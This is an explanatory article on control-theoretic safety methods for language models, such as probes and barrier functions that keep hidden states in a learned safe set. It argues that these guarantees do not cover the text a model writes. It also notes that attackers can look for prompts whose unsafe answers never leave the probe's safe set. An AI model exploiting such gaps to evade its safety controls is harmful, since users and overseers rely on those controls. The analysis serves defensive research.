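# Does keeping a language model's hidden states in a safe set make its text safe?

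## Hidden states, probes and what an invariance guarantee says

A large language model is a neural network that continues a text one small piece at a time. For each piece it computes long lists of intermediate numbers, called hidden states, which carry much information about the text, including whether it is insulting or dangerous. Since 2024 several research groups have built safety methods that use this information. They train a small classifier on the hidden states, label the region on one side of its boundary safe, and push the states back towards that region when they leave it while the model writes. The mathematics comes from control theory, the branch of engineering that keeps robots and aircraft within their operating limits. It offers a proof about where the states will be, which is rare in work on language models. But users see only the text, and a proof about the states applies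 to the text only if further conditions hold.

Cheng and Amo Alonso (2024), in *LiSeCo*, explain the appeal of such proofs by distinguishing steering from control, two terms the literature tends to mix up. They use "steering" to mean nudging a model's internal states in a direction that tends to go with better output, without guaranteeing where the states end up, and "control" to mean keeping the states inside a specified set with a formal guarantee.

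### How a transformer writes

Most current language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and replace each token with a vector of a few thousand numbers. A series of layers then revises these vectors in turn. The hidden state at a given layer and token position is the vector the model computes there.

Each layer has an attention step, which lets each position use information from earlier positions, followed by a feed-forward step, which transforms each position separately. In the attention step, the layer computes three vectors from every hidden state, called a query, a key and a value. It compares the query of the current position with the keys of all positions so far, turns the matches into weights that add up to one, and uses the weighted average of the values to update the current hidden state. No position uses information from later ones,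 so only the last position has access to the whole text.

After the final layer, the model multiplies the hidden state at the last position by a matrix to get one score for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. The decoding software draws one token according to these probabilities and appends it to the text. The process repeats with the longer text until the model produces a stop token or reaches a length limit. The *prefix* is the prompt together with the tokens generated so far.

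Earlier positions cannot attend to later ones, so a new token leaves their keys and values unchanged. In practice, the software stores these keys and values instead of recomputing them at each step. It sends only the new token through the layers, where the token attends to the stored keys and values. Each step therefore passes the token it sampled and the stored keys and values to the next step.

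The stored keys and values matter for any method that edits hidden states. Suppose a method changes the output of layer 20 at position 50. The layers above compute their keys and values for position 50 from the changed state, so later tokens can draw on the change. But the edit doesn't alter the keys and values that the first 20 layers have already stored for position 50, or anything stored for positions 1 to 49, and later tokens can draw on those too.

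### Probes and learned safe sets

A *probe* is a small classifier that predicts a property of the text, such as toxicity, from a hidden state. The simplest kind, a linear probe, takes the dot product of the hidden state $h$ and a weight vector $w$. It then applies the sigmoid function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, so the output can be read as a probability.

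To train their toxicity probes, Cheng and Amo Alonso took 30,000 online comments and had an existing toxicity model rate each one. That model is an example of a *text scorer*, the human, rule or model that judges whether finished text is unsafe. They then ran the comments through the language model, recorded the hidden state of the last token at each layer, and fitted one probe per layer to reproduce the scorer's ratings. The *learned safe set* at a layer consists of the hidden states that the probe scores as safe. With a linear probe and a threshold $p$ this set is

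$$\{\,h : \sigma(w^\top h) \le p\,\} = \{\,h : w^\top h \le \ln\tfrac{p}{1-p}\,\},$$

a half-space: everything on one side of a flat boundary in a space of thousands of dimensions.

What a probe learns depends on how its training states are labelled. *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (Chen, As and Krause, 2025) trains its defence against adversarial prompts on the hidden states of every token in a response, and gives each state the label of the whole response. *Barrier Steering* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) does the same. An unsafe response of 200 tokens then supplies 200 unsafe examples, and the tokens in a polite opening sentence get the same label as those in the dangerous instruction that follows it. "Unsafe" in such a training set means roughly that the state comes from a response that a scorer rejected. In the toxicity data of Cheng and Amo Alonso, it means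 that the text up to this point reads as toxic. A boundary that separates states well by one of these properties may separate them badly by the other.

### Forward invariance and the barrier condition

A set is *forward invariant* for a system if every trajectory that starts in the set stays in it. For example, a ball released at rest below the rim of a frictionless bowl never leaves the bowl. Most systems don't stay in the desired set on their own, so control engineers add an input that they can choose at every moment and ask which choices keep the system in the set.

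Let the state $h$ move according to $\dot h = f(h) + g(h)u$. Here $\dot h$ is the rate of change of the state, $f(h)$ is the way it would move by itself, $u$ is the input that the controller chooses, and $g(h)$ describes how the input acts on the state. Let $b(h)$ be a smooth function that is zero or positive exactly on the safe set. The barrier condition, in the simple form that Tran and colleagues use, is

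$$\nabla b(h)^\top \big(f(h) + g(h)u\big) \;\ge\; -\alpha\, b(h).$$

The gradient $\nabla b(h)$ points in the direction in which $b$ grows fastest, and the left-hand side is the rate at which $b$ changes as the system moves. The constant $\alpha > 0$ sets how fast $b$ may fall. If the controller always has an input that satisfies the condition, $b$ is a *control barrier function*.

When $\alpha = 0.5$, $b$ may fall at a rate of up to 1 per unit of time where $b = 2$, well inside the set. The limit drops to 0.1 where $b = 0.2$, and on the boundary, where $b = 0$, $b$ may not fall at all. The system must therefore slow its approach as it nears the boundary, so it never crosses. Outside the set, $b$ is negative and the right-hand side is positive, so $b$ must rise, which moves the system back towards the set.

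The theorem behind this assumes that the system starts inside the set, that the equation for $\dot h$ is right, and that the condition holds at every instant. It assumes nothing about what $b$ measures. *Stopping LLMs from Going Rogue* (Silvestre, Rodríguez Abella and Tabuada, 2025) proves that, in its model of a transformer, practically any smooth function can serve as a barrier, provided there is always some direction in which its value changes. The paper presents this generality as a strength, and it does let an engineer use whatever toxicity score is available, but a score fitted to random labels would come with the same guarantee.

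### LiSeCo, SaP and BarrierSteer

LiSeCo, short for Linear Semantic Control, makes the smallest change that brings a hidden state into the half-space of a linear probe. Cheng and Amo Alonso began with a harder problem, the smallest total change across all the layers at once, and gave it up because the layers are too irregular for an exact solution. They solve the problem at each layer separately instead, which gives a formula that the software can evaluate at once. If the probe's output exceeds $p$, the correction is

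$$\theta = \frac{\ln\frac{p}{1-p} - w^\top h}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\, w,$$

and otherwise it is zero. The method applies this at every layer after the eighth, to the position from which the model is about to predict a token. It can also hold the score between a lower and an upper limit.

For example, suppose the hidden state has two entries, $h = (1, 0.5)$, and the probe's weights are $w = (3, 4)$. Then $w^\top h = 5$, and the probe's toxicity probability is $\sigma(5) \approx 0.993$. With a threshold of $p = 0.5$, the logarithm term is $\ln 1 = 0$. Since $\lVert w\rVert^2 = 25$, the correction is $-\tfrac{5}{25}(3,4) = (-0.6, -0.8)$, a step of length 1. The new state is $(0.4, -0.3)$, which lies on the boundary because $w^\top h = 1.2 - 1.2 = 0$. Lowering the threshold to 0.005, the upper limit that worked best in the paper's experiments, changes the logarithm term to about $-5.29$ and makes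 the step about twice as long, which moves the original state to roughly $(-0.24, -1.15)$.

The correction changes the state only along $w$. The state's dot product with the perpendicular vector $(4, -3)$ is $4 \times 1 - 3 \times 0.5 = 2.5$ before the first correction and $4 \times 0.4 + 3 \times 0.3 = 2.5$ after it. In a real model, the correction changes the state along only one of thousands of dimensions. This is deliberate, since a small change does little damage to fluency, but the correction also leaves anything the probe does not measure unchanged.

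SaP, short for Safety Polytope, replaces the single flat boundary with many. A polytope is a region enclosed by flat faces, and each face can rule out a different kind of harm. The faces do not cut through the hidden states directly. An encoder first expands the hidden state, which has 4,096 entries in Llama2-7B, into 16,384 features, with a penalty during training that keeps most of them near zero. Chen and colleagues found that individual faces then tend to specialise in particular topics, such as kidnapping or bullying. When a state $h$ violates a constraint, SaP looks for a replacement $h'$ that solves

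$$\min_{h'} \lVert h - h'\rVert_1 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \phi_k^\top \tilde f(h') \le \xi_k \ \text{ for every face } k,$$

where $\tilde f$ is the encoder, $\phi_k$ and $\xi_k$ are the direction and threshold of face $k$, and the subscript 1 means that the distance is the sum of the absolute differences. The method overwrites the state at layer 20 with the result and lets the model finish computing the next token. There is no closed formula for this problem, so the software takes 100 small gradient steps on a weighted sum of the distance and penalties for violated constraints. A penalty is weaker than a constraint. The search can stop while the state is still outside the polytope, and nothing in the procedure rules this out.

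BarrierSteer allows curved boundaries. Tran and colleagues train small neural networks as barrier functions $b_1, \dots, b_K$ so that safe states make all of them non-negative and unsafe states make at least one negative. They merge these into one smooth function $B$ that never exceeds the smallest of them, so $B \ge 0$ guarantees $b_k \ge 0$ for every $k$. At each new token, the method subtracts the previous token's hidden state at layer 20 from the current one and treats the difference as a velocity. If this velocity breaks the barrier condition, the method replaces it with the nearest velocity that satisfies it. It makes at most one correction per token. The correction also has a closed formula, so it takes about 2.4 milliseconds, whereas Tran and colleagues measured about 190 milliseconds for SaP on the same small model.

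Because BarrierSteer corrects the velocity, its result can differ from a projection onto the boundary. Suppose the state is a single number and $B(h) = h$, so positive numbers are safe, and let $\alpha = 0.01$, the value in the paper's main comparison. If the previous state was 1 and the new one is $-2$, the velocity is $-3$. The condition requires a velocity of at least $0.02$, so the corrected state is $1.02$, which is inside the safe set. If the previous state was instead $-1$, already outside the set, as it may well be after a hostile prompt, the same new state is corrected to $-0.98$. This is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees only that the violation shrinks over time when a state is outside the set, but the state passed to the next layer is still unsafe by the barrier's measure. A larger $\alpha$ speeds up the return, but it also increases refusals of harmless requests and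 reduces general ability.

### Three meanings of time

Invariance is a property defined over time. A language model has no built-in clock, so each method needs its own definition of time, and these definitions differ.

In Cheng and Amo Alonso's formulas for LiSeCo, the time index $t$ counts layers, so a trajectory is the path of one hidden state from the first layer to the last. It ends before the model samples the next token, and each new token starts a new trajectory. Every layer has its own probe and therefore its own safe half-space. A layer can still move a corrected state out of the safe region, in which case the next correction brings it back. The method therefore guarantees, separately for each layer, that the corrected state lies in that layer's half-space.

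BarrierSteer stays at layer 20 and treats each token as one time step. This is closer to what most people would mean by keeping a conversation safe, but it fits the mathematics less well because the hidden state does not change smoothly from one token to the next. The software draws a token, perhaps an unlikely one, and twenty layers compute a new state from it and from everything in the store. Tran and colleagues model this as $\dot h = u$, which assumes that the controller can set the state's velocity freely. They trust the model only for a single step near the current state, so the method checks the barrier again at every token and their theorem establishes only *local* invariance. SaP also acts once per token at layer 20, but Chen and colleagues prove no invariance theorem for it.

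Another family of methods treats depth as continuous. Silvestre and colleagues replace the stack of layers with a smooth flow in which the vectors for all tokens of the prefix move together, and they let the controller push only the first token. They compute a toxicity score from the last token's vector, which the model uses to predict the next token. Because the push reaches the last token through attention, it directly changes the score's second derivative with respect to depth, not its first, so the method needs a second-order barrier condition. Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation*, add a buffer, so the state must stay a fixed distance from the boundary.

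Time in the theorem corresponds to depth in the network, so one run covers a single pass through the layers. When the software appends a token, time returns to zero and the longer prefix supplies a new starting point, which must again satisfy the theorem's starting conditions. Singh and colleagues note that their guarantee doesn't cover a prompt that begins too close to the boundary or moves towards it too fast. Their simulation, with two tokens and a single attention head, also illustrates the gap between a continuous theorem and a program that runs in steps. In 150 undisturbed trials, no trajectory crossed the safety boundary, but 1.3% entered the buffer that the theorem rules out entering.

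So the meaning of "the state stayed safe throughout the answer" depends on the method. For a 300-token answer from a 32-layer model, under LiSeCo it would mean that about 7,000 states, one for each controlled layer and token, were each in a safe set. Under BarrierSteer, it would mean that a single chain of 300 states at one layer stayed in the safe set. Under the first-token filters, it would mean that 300 unconnected curves through an idealised network did so.

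### From safe states to safe text

Chen and colleagues devote half a sentence to the step from hidden states to text, writing that next-token predictions within the polytope "are therefore safe". Silvestre and colleagues go further and conclude that their change to the model is enough to keep its output from ever becoming toxic.

Other researchers in this line of work claim less. Cheng and Amo Alonso prove where the hidden states lie, but they present the claim that the output will follow as a hypothesis for experiments to test. Tran and colleagues list as a limitation that their guarantees apply to latent representations (hidden states) "rather than providing strict worst-case guarantees for generated text". Singh and colleagues restrict their results to the mathematical model and the score, and disclaim any guarantee about how a deployed system will behave. They note that their equations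 leave out the random sampling of tokens.

People deploy a defence to make a model's output safe. Read as a claim about that output, Chen and colleagues' "therefore" sentence is an inference. The premise is that the hidden state lies in the learned safe set at every token, and the conclusion is that a competent text scorer would find nothing unsafe in the finished answer. A proof of forward invariance can supply the premise, but the step from there to the conclusion needs separate support. If "safe" just means "inside the polytope", the sentence is true by definition but doesn't establish that the text is safe. Chen and colleagues do say elsewhere that the theory of their method still lacks rigour.

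## What must be true for safe states to imply safe text

Even a proof that every hidden state lies in the learned safe set guarantees safe text only if two more things are true. No state in that set can belong to unsafe text, and the states the software checked must belong to the text the user receives.

A hidden state can "belong" to the text that produced it or to the text the model writes from it next, and the two meanings need different conditions. The LiSeCo paper contains a condition for the later text, and a paper from control engineering contains one for the earlier text.

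### From the state to the text that follows

Cheng and Amo Alonso state their condition in an appendix, as Lemma C.1. Let $a$ be the text scorer and $x_t$ the hidden state after layer $t$ of a model with $T$ layers. The remaining layers turn $x_t$ into output and the scorer rates the output, so the whole path from state to rating is one composite function:

$$a_t = a \circ l_T \circ l_{T-1} \circ \cdots \circ l_{t+1}.$$

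The lemma assumes that the probe's score $f_t(x)$ equals the scorer's rating $a_t(x)$ at every point $x$ of the activation space. If so, keeping the score in an allowed range $\mathcal{A}^*$ also keeps the rating in that range.

Since the two functions agree everywhere, $f_t$ and $a_t$ map the same states into $\mathcal{A}^*$. The correction lets only those states through to layer $t+1$, so every resulting rating lies in $\mathcal{A}^*$. The paper writes this conclusion as an equality, with the ratings filling all of $\mathcal{A}^*$, which is slightly too strong. If the allowed range runs from 0 to 0.3 and no state leads to a rating of exactly 0.2, the ratings fill only part of it. This error doesn't affect safety, which requires only that no rating fall outside the range.

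The lemma therefore depends almost entirely on the assumption. The left-hand side is a dot product followed by a sigmoid. The right-hand side, starting from layer 20 of a 32-layer model, is twelve more layers of attention and feed-forward steps, then the choice of a token, then a second neural network that reads the result. The lemma requires the two sides to agree even at points that no real text produces, because a correction can move a state to such a point, where the probe's score must still be right. The training data can't help with this because every training state comes from a real comment.

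It is also doubtful that $a_t$ is a function of $x_t$ at all. The later layers also use the stored keys and values of earlier positions, so the same vector $x_t$ can lead to different continuations after different prompts. The scorer rates a whole text, but one pass through the layers produces only one token, so the rating also depends on all the later passes and their random draws. A probe that takes one vector as input could at best predict an average rating over everything outside that vector.

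Cheng and Amo Alonso call the conditions preliminary, say that such strong assumptions rarely hold in practice, and add that the probe would also have to be learned perfectly from data. They also see some value in a mismatch between the probe's score and the text. When they hold the score in a range, text that matches is evidence that the model uses the direction the probe found, but if the text doesn't match, the probe may have found something that only correlates with the property.

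A bounded error is enough for safety, although the lemma assumes the probe equals $a_t$ exactly. If the two never differ by more than $\eta$, then holding the probe's score at or below $\alpha^{\max} - \eta$ keeps the rating at or below $\alpha^{\max}$. Singh and colleagues use the same step to allow a smooth substitute for the real classifier, since their filter needs a smooth toxicity score and many real classifiers aren't smooth. If the substitute is never off by more than 0.03 and the filter keeps it 0.1 away from the threshold, the real classifier's score stays at least 0.07 away. But $\eta$ is the largest error over all states, which could be any size even for a probe that is right on about 90% of validation comments, as LiSeCo's toxicity probes are at the middle layers.

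Safety also doesn't require the probe to accept every harmless state, since rejecting them makes the text worse but not more dangerous. The remaining requirement is that every state the probe accepts must lead to text that the scorer accepts.

### From the state back to the text that produced it

Control engineers face a similar problem when they design a controller using a compressed description of a machine. The full state $x$ of several vehicles may have too many variables for a safety proof, so an encoder $E$ maps it to a shorter latent state $z = E(x)$, and the engineer proves invariance for $z$. *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees* (Lutkus, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that such a proof also covers $x$ under two conditions, one on the safe set and one on the dynamics.

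Let $S_x$ be the real safe set, and let a superscript $c$ mean "everything outside". The latent safe set must be

$$S_z = \big(E(S_x^c)\big)^c.$$

The safe latent set $S_z$ contains every latent state that is not the code of an unsafe real state. If $E(x)$ lies in $S_z$, then $x$ is safe, because $S_z$ excludes the code of every unsafe state.

This construction is cautious, so it excludes harmless states when the encoder discards the information that distinguishes them from dangerous ones. Suppose an encoder records the distance between two cars but not their speeds. A gap of 20 metres is harmless when both cars are parked and dangerous when one is approaching at 100 km/h. Both situations have the same code, so $S_z$ must exclude it, and the controller has to avoid the harmless situation too. Lutkus and colleagues note this loss in a footnote. They also note that when the latent state has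 fewer dimensions than the real one, it can shrink to zero while the real state stays at a distance of 1 from its target, so a proof that $z$ is stable doesn't show that the real state is.

The condition on the dynamics concerns prediction. Let $f$ be one real step of the system under control and $f_z$ the step that the latent model predicts. The prediction error is the largest distance between the code of the real next state and the predicted code:

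$$\gamma = \sup_x \lVert E(f(x)) - f_z(E(x)) \rVert.$$

Let $b$ be a barrier function on the latent space whose value changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. In the latent model it satisfies $b(f_z(z)) \ge (1-\alpha)\,b(z)$, the version of the barrier condition for a system that moves in steps. The real system then satisfies

$$b\big(E(f(x))\big) \;\ge\; (1-\alpha)\, b\big(E(x)\big) - L\gamma,$$

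so each real step can lose up to $L\gamma$ more than planned. The losses don't accumulate without limit. If $b$ starts at $-L\gamma/\alpha$ or above, its next value is at least

$$-(1-\alpha)\frac{L\gamma}{\alpha} - L\gamma = -\frac{L\gamma}{\alpha},$$

which is the same floor. The real system therefore stays in the set where $b \ge -L\gamma/\alpha$. That set is larger than the one the engineer drew, and the theorem requires the larger set to fit inside $S_z$. In effect the engineer must leave a band of width $L\gamma/\alpha$, measured in the barrier's value, inside the true boundary. With $L = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.05$, the band is 0.1 wide for $\alpha = 0.5$ and 5 wide for $\alpha = 0.01$.

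Lutkus and colleagues test the theory on two small systems: a pole balancing on a cart, which they compress from four dimensions to two, and a pair of vehicles that must not collide. They say that planning in latent spaces built from camera images has worked in practice but gives no stability or invariance guarantees for the controlled system. So even in robotics, it is unusual to extend a guarantee from the latent space to the system itself.

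For a language model, the full state is the prefix, and the encoder is the first part of the network, read at the last token. The unsafe states are the prefixes that the text scorer rejects. The set that corresponds to $S_z$ is the *sound safe set*, the hidden states that no unsafe text can produce. If the learned safe set lies inside the sound one, any unedited hidden state in the learned set comes from safe text. Training a probe does not ensure this, because it only pushes the hidden states of unsafe texts in the data out of the learned set, which would have to exclude the hidden state of every possible unsafe text.

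The condition on the dynamics looks even harder to meet. A latent model would have to predict the next hidden state from the current one, for every prefix, within a known error. But the next state depends on the stored keys and values and on the sampled token. If two possible tokens lead to states a distance $D$ apart, any single prediction is off by at least $D/2$ for one of them, so the error bound $\gamma$ must be at least $D/2$.

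Predicting hidden states is necessary only to guarantee in advance that they will stay in the safe set. Once a text exists, one can compute its final hidden state and check whether it lies in the set. If the set is sound, meaning that it contains only the states of safe texts, passing this one check is enough to show that the text is safe.

### Six texts and one number

A toy model shows what can go wrong with the safe set. Its hidden state is a single number, it can write only six texts, and the probe counts every state up to 4.5 as safe.

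| Text | Text scorer | Hidden state | In the learned safe set? | In the sound safe set? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Thank you for the essay." | safe | 1 | yes | yes |
| "The second part needs work." | safe | 2 | yes | yes |
| "This is good work for a beginner." | safe | 3 | yes | no |
| "This is good work for a woman." | unsafe | 3 | yes | no |
| "Nobody should have to read this rubbish." | unsafe | 4 | yes | no |
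| "You are a worthless idiot." | unsafe | 6 | no | no |

The unsafe texts produce the states 3, 4 and 6, so the sound safe set is every number except those three. The learned safe set contains 3 and 4. A proof that the state never exceeds 4.5 would be correct but would still allow two of the three unsafe texts.

Better training could fix one of them. Lowering the threshold to 3.5 excludes the remark about rubbish without excluding any harmless ones, but it still allows the remark about a woman. That remark has the same hidden state as the harmless remark about a beginner, so no boundary can separate the two. The learned set fits inside the sound one only if the threshold drops below 3, say to 2.5, and then the model can't praise a beginner either.

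In a real model, two texts presumably rarely produce exactly the same vector of several thousand numbers. The sound safe set would then be almost the whole space, with a tiny hole for each unsafe text. No practical probe could trace a boundary around so many holes. In practice, safe and unsafe states must therefore lie far enough apart for a fairly simple boundary to separate them.

Suppose the threshold in the toy model is 2.5 and a correction moves the state of "You are a worthless idiot" from 6 to 2.5. The new state is in the learned set, and it is in the sound safe set only because no text produces it. Its membership in both sets is therefore no evidence that any text is safe.

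### After a correction

The same thing happens in real models. A robot's controller acts on the machine. The brakes slow the car, the sensors measure the new gap, and the encoder computes a new code from the measurement, so the latent state is still $E(x)$. A correction to a language model changes the code directly. The prefix $s$ and its encoding $E(s)$, which lies outside the learned safe set, don't change, but the next layer receives $E(s) + \theta$. This new state may lie inside the set, but it is not the encoding of $s$, and in general it needn't be the encoding of any text. The transfer result of Lutkus and colleagues is about $E(x)$, so it applies to $E(s)$, which the method has replaced with $E(s) + \theta$.

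A defender of these methods can fairly answer that a correction is meant to change the text that follows, not to describe the text so far, and that it often succeeds because the later layers compute the next token from the corrected state. But this is a claim about how the state affects later text, so it needs something like the assumption of Lemma C.1.

A model's text can still have an unwanted property after its hidden states have been corrected. Cheng and Amo Alonso gave models English prompts and corrected the states so that the probes scored them as Spanish. Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B tended to switch to Spanish straight after the prompt, but Gemma-2-2b kept writing English for several tokens while its corrected states were already in the Spanish region. The paper lists this lag as a limitation of the method, LiSeCo, for prompts that already have the unwanted property, and recommends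 using it to prevent a problem rather than to reverse one. The lag is harmless when the unwanted text is merely in English, but even a few tokens of a dangerous instruction may do harm.

To measure how often this happens, one can run the finished text, with its prompt, through the unedited model and apply the probe to the resulting states. If the corrections worked, these states should fall in the learned safe set without further correction. If they fall outside it, the model has written text that the method's own probe rejects, which establishes the failure without a human judge. If they fall inside it and the text scorer still rejects the text, the probe's boundary is wrong.

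In the toy model with a threshold of 3.5, suppose the software corrects a state and the model writes the remark about rubbish anyway. Re-encoding the text gives 4, so the test catches it. If the model instead writes the remark about a woman, re-encoding gives 3, so the text passes the test and only the scorer catches it. An attack success rate counts both as the same kind of failure, although the first needs stronger corrections and the second needs a better probe. Passing the test doesn't show that the text is safe, because the test misses any unsafe text that the probe misses.

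The test takes little extra computation for BarrierSteer and SaP. Their edits at layer 20 don't change anything the first 20 layers have stored, so the state just before each correction is the unedited model's encoding of the prefix. Logging these states and running one more pass for the last token would be enough. LiSeCo edits every layer after the eighth, so its states at higher layers already contain the effects of earlier corrections, and the test needs a fresh pass.

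### Do the states stay inside?

So far we have assumed that the states stay in the learned safe set. LiSeCo's formula ensures this by moving any state outside the allowed range to the edge of that range. Cheng and Amo Alonso tried target ranges from $0.01 \pm 0.01$ up to $0.99 \pm 0.01$ and found the corrected states in the right range for all three models and all three tasks. This confirms that the software applies the formula correctly, but the test could show little else, because the same probes determined the corrections and scored the results.

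BarrierSteer guarantees less. Tran and colleagues prove local invariance in Theorem 1 by assuming that the barrier functions are smooth and that the difference between the last two hidden states is a good approximation to how the state is moving. Choosing smooth networks satisfies the first assumption, but a token that changes the state abruptly can violate the second.

A state that starts outside the set may still be outside after its correction, and how far outside depends on $\alpha$. The proof bounds the violation after one step by $e^{-\alpha}$ times the violation before it. With $\alpha = 0.01$, the violation has to shrink by only about 1% per token, so half of it can remain after 69 tokens. With $\alpha = 0.5$, less than 1% would remain after ten. These figures are calculated from the idealised condition, not measured, and a real correction can do much better in a single step. It can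 also do worse over many steps, because the network computes each new state at layer 20 afresh from the tokens, and the next token can put the state back where it was.

States that start inside the safe set can leave it too. Suppose the state is a single number and the unsafe region is the interval between $-1$ and $1$, so that $B(h) = h^2 - 1$ is a suitable barrier. The state moves from $-2$, which is safe, to $0.5$, which is not, so its velocity is $2.5$. At $0.5$ the barrier's value is $-0.75$ and its gradient is $1$, so with $\alpha = 0.01$ the condition requires a velocity of at least $0.0075$. The actual velocity satisfies this, and the method makes no correction. The method checks the condition at $0.5$, where moving right leads out of the unsafe region through the far edge at $1$, so it accepts the same move that carried the state in. In continuous time this couldn't happen, because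 the state would have to cross the edge at $-1$ first, and the condition would stop it there.

Tran and colleagues reply that the one-step correction works well in their experiments. They also argue that a worst-case guarantee isn't achievable, because it would require a barrier whose safe set exactly matches the safety of the text for every prompt and answer. The backward reading doesn't need an exact match, since a learned set smaller than the sound one would also work. Their other reason, which is harder to answer, is that later layers and the choice of tokens can turn a state that looks safe into unsafe text, even with a perfect boundary at layer 20.

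The continuous-time theorem of Singh and colleagues proves invariance with a margin, but only while the states stay in a region where pushing the first token affects the score. Around points where the score is flat, that effect vanishes and the required push grows without limit, so the region excludes those points. The theorem also assumes the push can be as large as necessary. Before relying on the result for a particular trained model, someone would have to verify a condition on the attention weights throughout the region. The equations omit causal masking, the rule that no position uses information from later ones. Singh and colleagues leave the application to a pretrained model such as GPT-2 for future work.

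### A bound with two terms

The premises can also fail some of the time, and then it helps to count. Let $U$ be the event that the finished text is unsafe, and let $I$ be the event that every state stayed inside the learned safe set. An unsafe answer either comes with a state outside the set or it doesn't, so

$$P(U) = P(U \text{ and not } I) + P(U \text{ and } I) \;\le\; P(\text{not } I) + P(U \text{ and } I).$$

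The first term on the right is the probability that some state leaves the set, and the second is the probability that the text is unsafe even though every state stays inside. A proof of invariance makes the first term zero, but the second must still be found another way.

The second term, measured on the undefended model, can understate the risk that remains after a correction is added. Suppose an undefended model writes 1,000 answers. In 100 of them at least one state leaves the set, and 70 of those answers are unsafe. Of the other 900, 10 are unsafe. The unsafe share is 8%, and the bound gives 10% plus 1%, or 11%. Now add a correction that makes invariance perfect, so the states always stay inside the set. The first term drops to zero, but the second term now also counts any of the 100 corrected answers that are still unsafe. If the corrections made 50 of the 70 unsafe answers harmless,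 20 remain, and the total is 30 unsafe answers, or 3%. If the corrections moved the states without changing what the text says, the total is still 80, or 8%.

The bound's usefulness also depends on which states the event $I$ refers to. If $I$ refers to the corrected states, a method such as LiSeCo makes it certain, and the bound reduces to $P(U) \le P(U)$, which is trivially true. If $I$ refers to the states of the re-encoded text, both terms are informative. The first is the share of answers that fail the re-encoding test, which the software can count automatically. The second is the share of answers that the probe accepts but the scorer rejects, which would be zero if the learned safe set were sound.

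All these probabilities depend on the prompts. An attacker can look for prompts whose unsafe answers never take the states out of the set, and keeping the states in the set prevents none of those answers. Estimating the second term requires running a text scorer on the defended model's answers to prompts like those it will receive in use.

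## The measured gap between safe states and safe text

LiSeCo's experiments measure both the score that the software imposes on the hidden states and the text that follows. *Linearly Controlled Language Generation with Performative Guarantees* (Cheng, Baroni and Amo Alonso, 2024) first tested LiSeCo only on toxicity. The current version of the paper adds sentiment and output language, and covers Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-2b and Mistral-7B.

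### Requested scores and resulting text

For each task, Cheng and colleagues took 1,000 sentences from the datasets used to train the probes and cut each to its first ten words. For toxicity and sentiment, they kept the harmless openings that the uncorrected model continued in a toxic or negative way, and added an equal number that it continued harmlessly. This left 500 prompts per model for sentiment, but only 186 for toxicity on Llama, 160 on Gemma and 180 on Mistral, because the models seldom produced toxic text. The language task had 200 prompts, half English and half Spanish. Because the toxicity and sentiment prompts were selected this way, about half the uncorrected answers are unsafe. This makes the effect of a correction easier to see, but the tests are a poor guide to how often a model misbehaves in ordinary use.

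The models wrote up to 100 tokens per prompt, with a temperature of 1, a repetition penalty of 1.2 and top-p sampling at 0.3. Top-p sampling at 0.3 limits each choice to the smallest set of most likely tokens that together cover 30% of the probability. If the most likely token alone has more than 30%, the model always picks it. This makes the text much less random than it would be with looser settings. A text counted as toxic or negative if the scorer rated it above 0.5.

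The corrected states always scored in the requested range. To measure the effect on the text, Cheng and colleagues narrowed the range to $\alpha \pm 0.01$ and plotted the share of unsafe texts for different values of $\alpha$. In every task and model, the share fell steadily as $\alpha$ fell. But the share didn't equal $\alpha$, and for toxicity and sentiment some unsafe text remained even at the lowest settings.

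If the assumption of Lemma C.1 held, every text's rating would be within 0.01 of $\alpha$. The toxic share, meaning the share of texts rated above 0.5, would then stay at zero until $\alpha$ came close to 0.5 and jump to 100%. The share would instead rise in a straight line if the probe's score were a well-calibrated probability, so that 30% of texts were toxic at $\alpha = 0.3$. The measured shares follow neither pattern. The scorer also rates most texts close to 0 or close to 1 for toxicity, so hardly any text could have a rating of 0.3, whatever the correction did. Only low values of $\alpha$ matter for safety, and there both patterns would give almost no toxic text.

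The samples have only 160 to 186 prompts, so a toxic share of 20% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points. Cheng and colleagues call the effect of the extreme settings significant because error bars of one standard error don't overlap. But such bars can be separate when the difference is only 1.4 times its own standard error, and the usual threshold is about 2. The steady trend across settings, models and tasks is better evidence than any single comparison.

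LiSeCo's guarantee about hidden states gave it no large advantage in controlling the sentiment of the text. Cheng and colleagues describe it as competitive with AcT, a method that shifts hidden states by a map learned from examples and doesn't guarantee where they end up. LiSeCo's text stayed more natural than AcT's, since LiSeCo doesn't change a state that the probe already accepts.

Steering the models from English to Spanish almost fully succeeded. A separate language classifier put the average probability that the continuations were Spanish at 0.987 for Llama, 0.988 for Mistral and 0.913 for Gemma. Gemma probably scored lower partly because it wrote some English before switching. These figures are for sentences like those in the training data, and results on other kinds of text were mixed.

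The gap is also clearest in the language task, because Cheng and colleagues varied which layers they corrected. The table gives the average probability that the text was Spanish.

| Layers corrected | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-2b | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First layer only | 0.437 | 0.456 | 0.467 |
| Middle layer only | 0.783 | 0.456 | 0.574 |
| Last layer only | 0.400 | 0.446 | 0.416 |
| All layers below index 8 | 0.803 | 0.456 | 0.763 |
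| All layers from index 8 up | 0.987 | 0.919 | 0.988 |
| All layers | 0.987 | 0.964 | 0.975 |

In every row, the formula puts the state at each corrected layer on the Spanish side of that layer's boundary, but the text ranges from about 40% to 99% Spanish. The comparison includes no figure for the uncorrected models. But Gemma's average is 0.456 in three rows, which suggests that those corrections had no effect on its language and that many of the prompts were Spanish to begin with.

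Correcting only the last layer worked worst on all three models, even though no later layer can undo that correction. The model chose each token from a state that the probe scored as Spanish, but the average probability of Spanish text was below 0.45. The correction had changed too little of whatever the output step used to choose between the languages.

### Reading a property and changing it

Cheng and colleagues conclude that a property can be linearly decodable without being exactly controllable. It is decodable if some weight vector $w$ predicts it from the hidden state. It is controllable if moving the state along $w$ changes the text by a predictable amount. Training a probe tests only whether the property is decodable.

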